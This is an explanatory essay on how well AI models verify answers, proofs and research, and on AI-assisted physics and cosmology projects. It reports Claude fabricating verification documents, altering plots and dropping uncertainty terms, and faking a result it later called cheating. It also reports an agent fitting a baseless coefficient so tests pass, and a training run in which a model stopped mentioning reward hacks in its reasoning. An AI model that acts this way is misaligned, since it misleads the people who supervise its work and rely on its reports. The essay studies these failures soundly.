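A second model can review an answer without having made the mistakes in it. This verifier receives a problem and a proposed solution, usually reasons about them in writing, and then judges the solution correct or incorrect. People use the verdict to filter out rejected answers or to prompt the first model to try again.

### What a single check achieves

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and a verifier catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 120 of the 300 wrong ones and 630 of the 700 right ones. The share of accepted answers that are still wrong is

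0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 16%

If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong at the start, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the general formula is

*e*(1 − *r*) / (*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*))

The check roughly halves the error rate but also rejects 70 correct answers. Accuracy rises from 70% among all answers to 84% among the accepted ones, a gain of 14 percentage points. The same verifier would gain 19 points if half of the answers were correct at the start, and 2.7 points if 95% were.

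### Own, related and unrelated solutions

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference verifier gain and uses it to compare verifiers. The study tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The main comparisons cover 21 finished models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The other 16 were base models, which have learned only to continue text.

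The models worked on nine tests: Sudoku, small logic puzzles, multiplication of 4×4 matrices, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, everyday knowledge, and three sets of questions on the natural and social sciences. Every problem had an answer that a program could check, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

Verifier gain also estimates how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The researchers tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. The estimate predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. It is best treated as an upper limit, because retrying doesn't help with problems that the first model never gets right.

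Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger within the family, and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from judging their own solutions than weaker models did. They were also more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

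The models that were better at solving problems still gave more accurate verdicts overall. But if 95% of the answers are right, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. Lu and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a verifier by the accuracy of its verdicts.

Reasoning models may gain little from judging their own work because they have already checked it once and missed the errors that remain. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

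Part of the advantage of unrelated verifiers probably comes from differences in strength between the models. A strong model that checks its own solutions has few errors to find, while the other families include much weaker models, whose solutions leave more room for improvement. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of relatedness from the effect of strength, and it does not establish that a weak model from another company is a better verifier than a strong model from the same family.

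The model families are also loosely defined. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model, but they count as unrelated to Qwen. This could understate the effect of models being related.

As when models reviewed their own work, gains also depended on how easy the answers were to check. They were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and both kinds of mathematics than for knowledge questions, where a verifier that lacks a fact cannot work it out by reading the answer more carefully.

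### Why similar models miss the same errors

A verifier often checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. In the egg problem from the MATH test, Llama 3.3 overlooked the minimum of 200 eggs and answered 157. A verifier that overlooks the same minimum will also get 157 and accept the answer. Models trained on the same text or built from the same base model are more likely to misread a problem in the same way.

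Lu and colleagues measured how similar 12 of the models were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, both within model families and across them. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, gave the same result across families. The researchers adjusted this measure for each solver, which is roughly like comparing different verifiers on the same solver's work. Weak solvers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

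Errors that every verifier misses limit how much several checks can catch together. The table continues the example of 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and assumes an answer must pass every check. In the last two rows, every verifier misses the same quarter of the errors and independently misses a fifth of the rest, so each one alone still catches 60%.

| Checks | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
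|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| Three, fully independent | 19 | 510 | 3.6% |
| Three that always agree | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| Three that share a quarter of the errors | 77 | 510 | 13% |
| Six that share a quarter of the errors | 75 | 372 | 17% |

Three independent checks reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 3.6%, but also reject 190 of the 700 right answers. If the verifiers share even a quarter of the errors, most of that benefit disappears. Adding more such verifiers eventually makes the accepted answers worse, because each one rejects some correct answers while the shared errors remain.

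Models from different companies are less likely to make the same errors, but they still can. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, such models gave matching wrong estimates.

### Models as graders of proofs

A proof usually has no final number to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to follow the argument. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and passed 67.7% of them. Seven models from seven companies then graded the same proofs.

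The table shows three of the seven judges. The paper reports the first two columns and DeepSeek's 12.3%. The other figures follow from these and the experts' pass rate.

| Judge | Proofs passed (%) | Flawed proofs passed (%) | Sound proofs failed (%) | Passed proofs that are flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2 | 27 |

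GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each caught about 60% of the flawed proofs and wrongly flagged about 10% of the correct ones, almost exactly like the verifier in the worked example. Filtering the proofs through either model would lower the share of flawed proofs from 32% to 17% or 18%. Filtering them through Llama 4 Maverick would lower it only to 27%.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because the flawed proofs it passed offset the sound ones it failed. In 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 flawed ones and fail about 83 sound ones. A similar pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a model and an expert agree about individual proofs.

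The published grading prompt calls for a score and no other text. Models without a separate reasoning stage, such as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, would have had no chance to work through a proof before grading it, so the results may understate what they can do. Drafting the marking guides, which the experts then revised, may have helped GPT-5.2 Pro match the experts.

The direction of the errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept standard steps without a written justification, while the models mark proofs down for omitting it.

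All seven judges missed one circular argument. The problem was about ways of mapping a set of numbers onto itself that preserve addition and multiplication. The proof, by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had to show that such a mapping leaves every fraction unchanged, and it assumed this in order to prove it. The expert gave the proof 0.5, and the models gave it full marks. The claim is true and appears in algebra textbooks, so the models may have accepted it because they recognised it. (This is a guess, but it would explain why seven models from different companies made the same mistake.)

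A judge can also fail a flawed proof for the wrong reason. One proof in graph theory never used the assumption that the graph is connected, which the result depends on. GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.75, below the pass mark, because the text broke off before the end. This counts as a caught error, but a model that received the criticism would finish the text and leave the flaw in place.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

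Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems, in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Human experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measures agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. As before, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

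Two human graders had an agreement score of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark on 85%. The models scored below 0.70 when given the marking scheme and a reference solution, and at most 0.53 without them. The test covers only six problems, and the 20 models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none of the leading models of December 2026.

The marking scheme often changed the direction of the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave on average more than one mark too many with the scheme and about half a mark too few without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned off gave 2.1 marks too many with the scheme and 2.5 too few without it. The scheme may have led to excess marks because the flawed solutions were altered copies of the reference solution. A model that compared the two would find them nearly identical and might miss a change that invalidates the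 proof.

Repeated grading by the same model helped little. With the marking scheme, taking the most common of 16 marks raised agreement by about 5% relative to a single attempt. The settings allowed little variation between attempts, so the 16 marks were far from independent.

Some models improved more with a different procedure, in which the model wrote an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judged which arguments were fairest. Compared with a 16-way vote, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning. The procedure needs a reference solution, so Ospanov and colleagues could not apply it to problems nobody has solved yet.

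### When experts check the flags

Human graders can also limit their review to the errors that a model reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. A model judge compared the proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation and flagged 29 errors. Two experts confirmed 26 and overturned the other three.

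The three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. Heath's proofs also deal with cubes, so the judge marked their absence from Claude's proofs as a gap. The experts ruled that Claude had proved the statements as it received them. In Heath's printed text, however, both propositions have a second sentence about cubes, so the judge had found a real difference from Euclid. The dataset had probably lost those sentences.

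About 90% of the flags were therefore correct, but the share of errors that the judge caught is unknown. The judge had instructions to treat a proof as valid unless it could document a definite error, which keeps false alarms low but probably lets some errors through. The experts also read 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as valid but different from Heath's, and found no errors. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with errors in up to about 15% of the 371.

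The judge found no errors in proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues report that these models made no errors, but they do not describe any expert review of the proofs.

### A failed call recorded as a rejection

Even good verifiers don't help if the software around them mishandles their verdicts. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system in which models tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what fraction the adversary can erase before the message is lost. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

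GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every claimed proof from a model, and all three had to approve it. If a call to one of these models failed or the program could not read the reply, the program recorded "not approved" so that these faults could not let an unchecked proof through.

Twelve attempted proofs reached the three verifier models, and none passed. In ten of the twelve reviews, Claude's verdict was missing, eight times because the program could not extract a structured answer from Claude's reply and twice because the call failed. Those ten proofs could not have been approved, whether or not they were correct. The system still finished its runs normally, and its records looked the same as if all three models had rejected the proofs on their merits.

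The faulty check marked everything as wrong. Treating a missing verdict as an approval would have been worse. The program should have recorded the verdict as missing, alerted the operator and run the review again.

Among the verifiers that worked, Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. All three claimed that the answer was exactly 2/3. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have reported a solution to the open problem three times. No expert has examined the three proofs, but the system made no progress on the problem. At least one of the three was probably Gemini's own work, because a system based on Gemini wrote ten of the twelve attempts. Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the benefit came from using another model, from getting a second opinion of any kind, or from not letting a model grade itself.

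The reviews also caused a problem when the system stored useful intermediate results from them, as well as from proofs, for later attempts. Of 93 stored results, 24 came from criticism of a rejected argument. For example, one review pointed out that an equation in a proof gives 4/9, not 5/8, and the system stored this correction without recording that the surrounding argument had failed. Such items appeared in 12% of the answers the models received when they searched the store. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to further errors.

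### Judging work that has no checkable answer

Unlike a proof, which is right or wrong even when graders disagree about its marks, a research proposal has no correct assessment, so researchers can only compare a model's judgment of it with that of experts.

A model's verdicts can depend heavily on how strict its instructions are. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B judged whether machine-learning research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of those that experts considered weak. With a stricter prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the weak proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones. The published scores imply that roughly three-quarters of the proposals were weak, so even with the stricter prompt, more than 60% of those the model accepted would have been weak.

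In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 19 models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. The estimate for human researchers is 77%.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses only pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with that researcher. The drawn scores favored the same proposal as that researcher in 77% of cases.

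That figure applies to the clearest cases. Before discussion and without the filters, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question, hardly better than chance. A low score on the test could therefore reflect poor judgment, or just disagreement with ten people who had six months to four years of experience in the field.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

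The evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance is also weak. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best score would probably have been close to 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and there was a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

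Baig and colleagues found two problems that lowered the models' scores. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

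Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

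## A physics paper calculated by Claude under a professor's supervision

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, directed Claude Opus 4.5 through a new calculation in particle physics. The paper came out in January 2026. In *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes the errors along the way and what it took to find them.

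Schwartz allowed himself to guide Claude only through text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 if it also came from text prompts alone. He picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. Before starting, he gave the leading models a single prompt asking for the whole paper, and they all failed.

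### The problem

When electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, new particles spray out. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray with a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if everything flies off in two opposite directions and 1 if the particles spread out evenly. For three particles, it depends only on how they share the energy. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are their energies, in units that make them add up to 2, then

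*C* = 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) / (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)

The largest possible value comes from equal energies. Each *x* is then 2/3, and *C* is 3/4.

Physicists predict how often each value of *C* occurs by adding up a series of terms. The first term allows for three particles, so it drops abruptly to zero above 3/4. The second allows for a fourth particle, but it grows without limit as *C* approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder. They smooth the curve by resummation, which means working out the part of every later term that causes the problem and adding those parts together.

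Resummation requires splitting the calculation into pieces. The "hard" piece describes the production of the three main particles, the "jet" pieces describe the narrow spray each of these becomes, and the "soft" piece describes low-energy particles. A factorization formula combines the pieces, and the rest of the paper depends on that formula.

### From plan to draft

Claude, GPT and Gemini each drafted a plan. Schwartz had the models merge the drafts, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage so it could look up earlier results.

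Most stages took only 15 to 35 minutes each. But Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and it agreed that there were 14 only when Schwartz pointed this out. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The final paper took 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a commentary that draws on the essay's appendix, puts Schwartz's time at 50 to 60 hours.

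### What Claude reported when asked to check

By 22 December the draft looked professional, and its curves matched a computer simulation of the collisions. Schwartz then read it closely and asked Claude to confirm that the draft contained all the results in its task files, and Claude found a wrong formula. Requests like this often turned up errors, probably because they gave the model two documents to compare. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3 (the natural logarithm of 3), Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had adjusted parameters until the plots matched, without finding the errors that caused the mismatch.

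After a few more days of corrections, Claude found no more mistakes when asked to double-check. Schwartz had it draw the final curve with an uncertainty band, which is made by repeating the calculation with different choices of certain energy scales. These choices would make no difference in an exact calculation, so the spread gives an idea of how much the missing terms could matter. Schwartz had asked for variations of the hard, jet and soft scales, but Claude dropped the hard variations because they were large, and then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz doesn't explain how he discovered this. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so the first plot's appearance would not have revealed the changes.

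Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its formulas, cut off after the first few terms, agreed with the known result. Claude repeatedly produced documents labelled as verification, with coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, Claude argued that the coefficients were right because they had been constructed in the paper to satisfy a consistency condition, which assumed what the check should have tested. When Schwartz objected, Claude conceded that the document "invents terms not in our paper" and verified nothing. Claude had fabricated the check, which would have left someone who saw only the word "verified" worse off than with no check.

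The most serious error was in the factorization formula. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not spot the error right away. Claude's own reviews never found it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude in a short prompt that the jet part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles, and Claude did so. As in the experiments with planted errors, detecting and locating the error was harder than correcting it.

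Some of the smaller errors were unsupported steps. The draft asserted that an extra low-energy particle raises *C* in proportion to its energy. In the finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the increase also depends on direction:

increase in *C* = (3/2) × (ω/*Q*) × sin²ψ

Here ω is the particle's energy, *Q* is the total energy and ψ is the angle between the particle and the plane of the three jets. A particle that stays in the plane has ψ = 0 and leaves *C* unchanged. The draft's version gets this case wrong. Claude found the mistake when Schwartz told it to start this part from scratch.

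In another case, Claude had to program a more precise version of the calculation, but it simplified a formula to fit a pattern from other examples. It wrote "You're absolutely right—I cheated!" after hours of debugging.

Schwartz writes that Claude faked results in the hope that he wouldn't notice. The altered plots and invented coefficients are in the files, but Claude's motive is much less certain. Its confession is generated text like any other, and it came after an accusation. Schwartz also observed that when he pressed Claude long enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification.

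He tried several ways to get more honest checks. His standing instructions told Claude never to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency", and to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know. He also found that Claude tended to stop after one error, so he recommends asking again until it finds no more. Both measures helped somewhat. But Claude had already stopped finding new errors while serious ones remained, so its failure to find more is a poor reason to stop checking.

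### Two checks that avoid redoing the work

Physicists have standard checks for testing a long calculation without repeating it. Claude had not chosen suitable checks on its own, so Schwartz went through them with it one at a time. Each one exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude needed about five minutes per check, while Schwartz estimates that a student doing one for the first time might need two weeks.

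One method is to compare a special case with a known answer. In 1997, Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber had worked out how the second term of the series grows just above the shoulder. Let *c* be the distance above 3/4, multiplied by 8/3. With five types of quark, the growth is proportional to

5.67 ln²*c* + 7.83 ln *c*

The resummed curve includes this term and all the later ones. If physicists discard the later ones, they must get the same two numbers. A mistake in the jet or soft piece will usually change at least one of those numbers, so the comparison can reveal the mistake even though nobody knows the full answer in advance.

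A simulation program called EVENT2 provides a further test of the same numbers. The paper subtracts the predicted growth from the simulated data and shows that the remainder levels off near the shoulder. With a wrong coefficient, the remainder would keep growing. (The paper also corrects a misprint in an earlier formula by Einan Gardi and Lorenzo Magnea for the region below the shoulder, and the corrected formula agrees with EVENT2.)

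The second method relies on a quantity that must not change. Each piece of the calculation depends on an energy scale that physicists choose for convenience, but the predicted distribution cannot depend on it. A journey works in a similar way. Moving the stopover changes the length of both stages, but the total stays the same. For the C-parameter, the effect of the scale on the hard piece has to equal the combined effect on the jet and soft pieces. Part of each effect is a multiple of ln 3, and in Schwartz's paper the multiples, leaving out a common factor, are:

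| Piece | Multiple of ln 3 |
|---|---|
| Hard | −2 |
| Jets | −4 |
| Soft | +2 |

Since −4 + 2 = −2, the condition holds. It would fail with the jet pieces that physicists use for thrust and heavy jet mass, two other measures of a collision's shape. Those have no ln 3 term, so the sum would be +2. The same substitution would also change the 7.83 in the known result to −4.62. Schwartz doesn't name the system that Claude copied from, but thrust or heavy jet mass is a likely candidate, because the paper explains at some length why their jet pieces don't apply.

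Neither check shows where the mistake is, and some mistakes pass. For example, an error that changed the hard and jet pieces by the same amount would satisfy the scale condition, though comparing with the known result would reveal it. It therefore helps to use several checks that depend on different parts of the calculation.

Checking a result against a known answer can also miss faulty steps that lead to it. The version of the paper dated 7 January 2026 seems to contain an example. Putting its expansion of the resummed curve into its formula for the distribution gives 11.33 ln²*c*, but the next equation has a coefficient of 5.67. The smaller coefficient is the 1997 value, and both EVENT2 and the full resummation formula support it, so the mistake is probably confined to the intermediate equations. The same version gives the product of two jet directions as 3, although the directions it lists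 give 3/2. A model can also tune a number until a test passes, as happened with a cosmology program.

Other projects rely on similar checks. Anthropic (2026) describes one in which GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, after human researchers had worked out the first few cases by hand. The formula satisfied an established relation between successive cases and a theorem about what happens when a particle's energy becomes very small.

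### What GPT and Gemini caught

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, then gave these to GPT and Gemini. He reports that Claude and GPT caught each other's errors. GPT solved the hardest integral, in the soft piece, and Claude incorporated the solution. Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign, but still went through the work himself and found a few places where all three had missed terms.

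His example concerns MS-bar, a convention for subtracting the infinite terms that calculations like this one produce. The convention also removes certain constants that always accompany the infinities, including log(4π), about 2.53. None of the three models seemed to apply the convention correctly, and none could account for a stray log(4π).

The essay doesn't count how many errors each model caught or missed, so its results can't be compared directly with the measured gains from a second model. The log(4π) error shows that a shared error can survive three reviews by models from three companies. One possible reason is that textbooks and papers use different conventions, and a model has to keep track of which one applies. Schwartz found that Claude was bad at this and kept going back to textbook conventions even after he made it write down the paper's own.

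### A year's work in two weeks

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a graduate student, or three to five months if he had worked alone without AI. Both figures are guesses, since he didn't do the project either way. With Claude it took two weeks, about 7 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone, which fits his claim that Claude sped up his research tenfold.

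He also says clearly that an expert had to judge the work. He was unusually well qualified to do so, having written a textbook on quantum field theory and helped develop the method that the paper extends. He had also published on thrust and heavy jet mass, from which the formula may have been copied. A physicist from another field would have had the same polished draft after three days but would have been far less likely to notice that its central formula was wrong.

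This evidence comes from a single project. Schwartz, who ran it, wrote the essay describing it, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the essay. Schwartz chose the problem because it suited the method, and the essay ends by advising students to buy a $20 subscription. It gives no total for the errors and no comparison with a similar project done by a student. The account of Claude's mistakes is easier to believe than the estimate of time saved, because neither Anthropic nor Schwartz had an obvious reason to exaggerate the mistakes, and Claude's quoted replies support the account.

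Duraisamy (2026), in *The final few feet*, calls Schwartz's essay the clearest account so far of how AI can affect theoretical science, and argues that people pay too little attention to how the scientist and the model interact. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, accepts that the tools speed up some work but calls Schwartz "not exactly unbiased". A colleague of Natelson's had found them much less effective on little-explored problems. Natelson also objects that the essay ignores what the tools cost, and points out that universities exist partly to train people. An anonymous reader of Natelson's post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. The essay doesn't mention any others, apart from the failed attempts to get this paper from a single prompt.

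Schwartz welcomes handing over routine work such as fits and debugging, but he acknowledges that graduate students learn largely by doing it. Without that practice, they would not become the experts who can recognise a formula that belongs to a different system, so their training also matters for error detection.

At a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2026, Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, strongly disagreed and argued that asking good questions remains a human strength. Their disagreement is about where research ideas come from and does not address how reliably a model can check a calculation.

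Claude Opus 4.5 is also a year old. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that extends to physics, a supervisor today would probably see fewer altered plots, but not necessarily fewer honest mistakes such as the copied formula.

### Written reasoning as a record

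A supervisor can find shortcuts by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works, but only if the model mentions them there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost reward for discussing a shortcut openly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures on these shortcuts, which are reward hacks, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended. During training, terms associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

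Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end, but the number the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would see a drop of about 10% and might conclude that the model had improved.

In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, and the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and did not train a production model, so the percentages may not apply to the models that people use. However, similar accidents have affected commercial models. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported a technical error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the training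 reward. The error affected several models, including Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that Schwartz used. This exposure alone does not show that those models learned to hide anything.

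## A cosmology program that passed its tests with a wrong formula

Schwartz compared a few numbers from a long calculation with known results. People can often check a new computer program more broadly with a reference test, in which they run an established program on the same inputs and compare all the outputs. An agent can run these tests and keep revising its code until the outputs match, with little human help. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), Nhat-Minh Nguyen describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it wrote a cosmology program this way over 12 days and 57 sessions. At one point the program passed every test because of a number that has no basis in the theory.

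### What the program computes

The program, CLAX-PT, predicts how galaxies cluster. Its main output is the power spectrum, which measures how much the density of galaxies varies at each scale. Cosmologists label scales by a wavenumber *k*, which is larger for shorter distances. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart, which produces a series of small wiggles in the power spectrum. Galaxies have since moved from their starting points, which blurs this distance and damps the wiggles.

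The damping depends on direction. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. This distorts the map along the line of sight and not across it. Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, give the standard formula. Apart from a term that is zero both along and across the line of sight, it multiplies the wiggles by

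exp(−*k*²Σ²[1 + *f*(2 + *f*)μ²])

Here Σ depends on how far galaxies have drifted, and *f* is the rate at which structure grows. μ is 0 for waves across the line of sight and 1 for waves along it. For galaxies seen as they were six billion years ago, *f* is about 0.8. At a scale where *k*²Σ² = 0.5, the wiggles then keep 61% of their height across the line of sight but only 20% along it.

CLAX-PT has about 2,100 lines and uses JAX, a Python library that can compute derivatives, which measure how each output changes when an input changes. Cosmologists fit such programs to survey data by trying many possible universes, or "cosmologies", each a set of values for quantities such as the amount of matter. They use the derivatives to decide which way to adjust those values.

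The reference was CLASS-PT, an established program written in C. The tests compared nine spectra at hundreds of values of *k*, with a target of agreement within about 1%. This target was reasonable, since Kobayashi and Akitsu's own program agrees with CLASS-PT about that closely. When an output was wrong, the agent could also compare intermediate results to find where the two programs first differed.

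### Fifteen problems

Nguyen sorted the documented problems by how much human help they needed:

| Who solved it | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 10 | An extra factor of *h*³ in several outputs |
| The agent, after the physicist noticed a wrong magnitude | 2 | A term with *k*/*h* squared instead of *k* squared |
| The physicist's judgment was needed | 3 | Damping that did not depend on direction |

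The *h* in the first two examples is the expansion rate of the universe divided by 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec, or about 0.67. Cosmologists build it into their units of length, so it is easy to include one time too many. The extra *h*³ reduced the affected outputs to about 30% of their correct values, and the reference tests helped the agent find the mistake. The agent also fixed equations it had copied incompletely and a grid with the wrong spacing.

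The extra *h* in the second example made one term about 2.2 times too large at every scale. Comparing the curves' shapes cannot reveal a constant factor like this, but the physicist noticed that the magnitude was wrong.

One of the ten problems was in a test. The test measured percentage error, but one output passed through zero, where even a tiny difference from the reference is a huge percentage error, so the test needed a different measure. Changing a test can be legitimate, but such changes deserve human attention because an agent can also pass a test by weakening it.

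The count of three is somewhat arbitrary. One was the design with the wrong damping, and the other two were the addition and removal of the same unexplained number, 50 minutes apart, so there were two distinct failures. Nguyen acknowledges that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 problems in total.

### Thirty-three sessions with the wrong design

CLASS-PT contains more than one version of the calculation, and the agent had modelled its program on one that did not suit the task. The program's design used the same damping in every direction. The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions adjusting coefficients within this design, while errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

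No coefficient could have solved the problem. In the example above, the correct factors are 61% and 20%, so any single factor is wrong in at least one direction. A coefficient chosen to give the right average over all directions at one scale gives the wrong average at others, because the damping changes with scale at a different rate in each direction. The program had to calculate the spectrum separately for a set of directions and apply the right damping to each before combining them.

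The agent's log for this period contained no contradictions or repeated attempts, only small variations on an approach that could not work. When the physicist asked the agent to reconsider which version of CLASS-PT it was following, it kept the same approach. It redesigned the program only after the physicist introduced the idea that the damping of the wiggles depends on direction.

The agent had already surveyed the CLASS-PT code, so it does not seem to have lacked access to the right formula. As with the copied formula in Schwartz's paper, it could fix the error once someone had identified what was wrong. It is less clear whether the hint had to be about physics, because Nguyen did not test whether pointing to the right part of CLASS-PT, without mentioning the physics, would have worked as well.

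### The number 0.27

The other failure involved a smaller part of the same calculation. If *x* stands for *k*²Σ², the standard formula multiplies the first approximation to the wiggles by

*e*^(−*x*) × (1 + *x*)

The extra *x* prevents double counting. The program adds a second, more accurate layer to the calculation, and that layer already contains the first part of the damping, roughly −*x*. The extra *x* cancels it, leaving the intended factor of *e*^(−*x*).

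On 9 April 2026 the agent replaced *x* with 0.27*x*. It had chosen 0.27 by fitting the program's output to CLASS-PT's for one standard cosmology. The spectra then agreed to better than 1%, because the factor compensated for a defect elsewhere in the program.

Suppose the heating bill includes a fixed charge of $10 a month on top of the $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The correct bill for 216 kilowatt-hours is $53.20, but a program that omits the fixed charge gives $43.20. Multiplying the program's result by 1.2315 corrects the bill for that month. If the heater uses only 50 kilowatt-hours the next month, the correct bill is $20.00, but the program with the multiplier gives $12.31. Testing the first month's bill again in cents or as a daily average would not expose the mistake, since these are the same bill in other forms.

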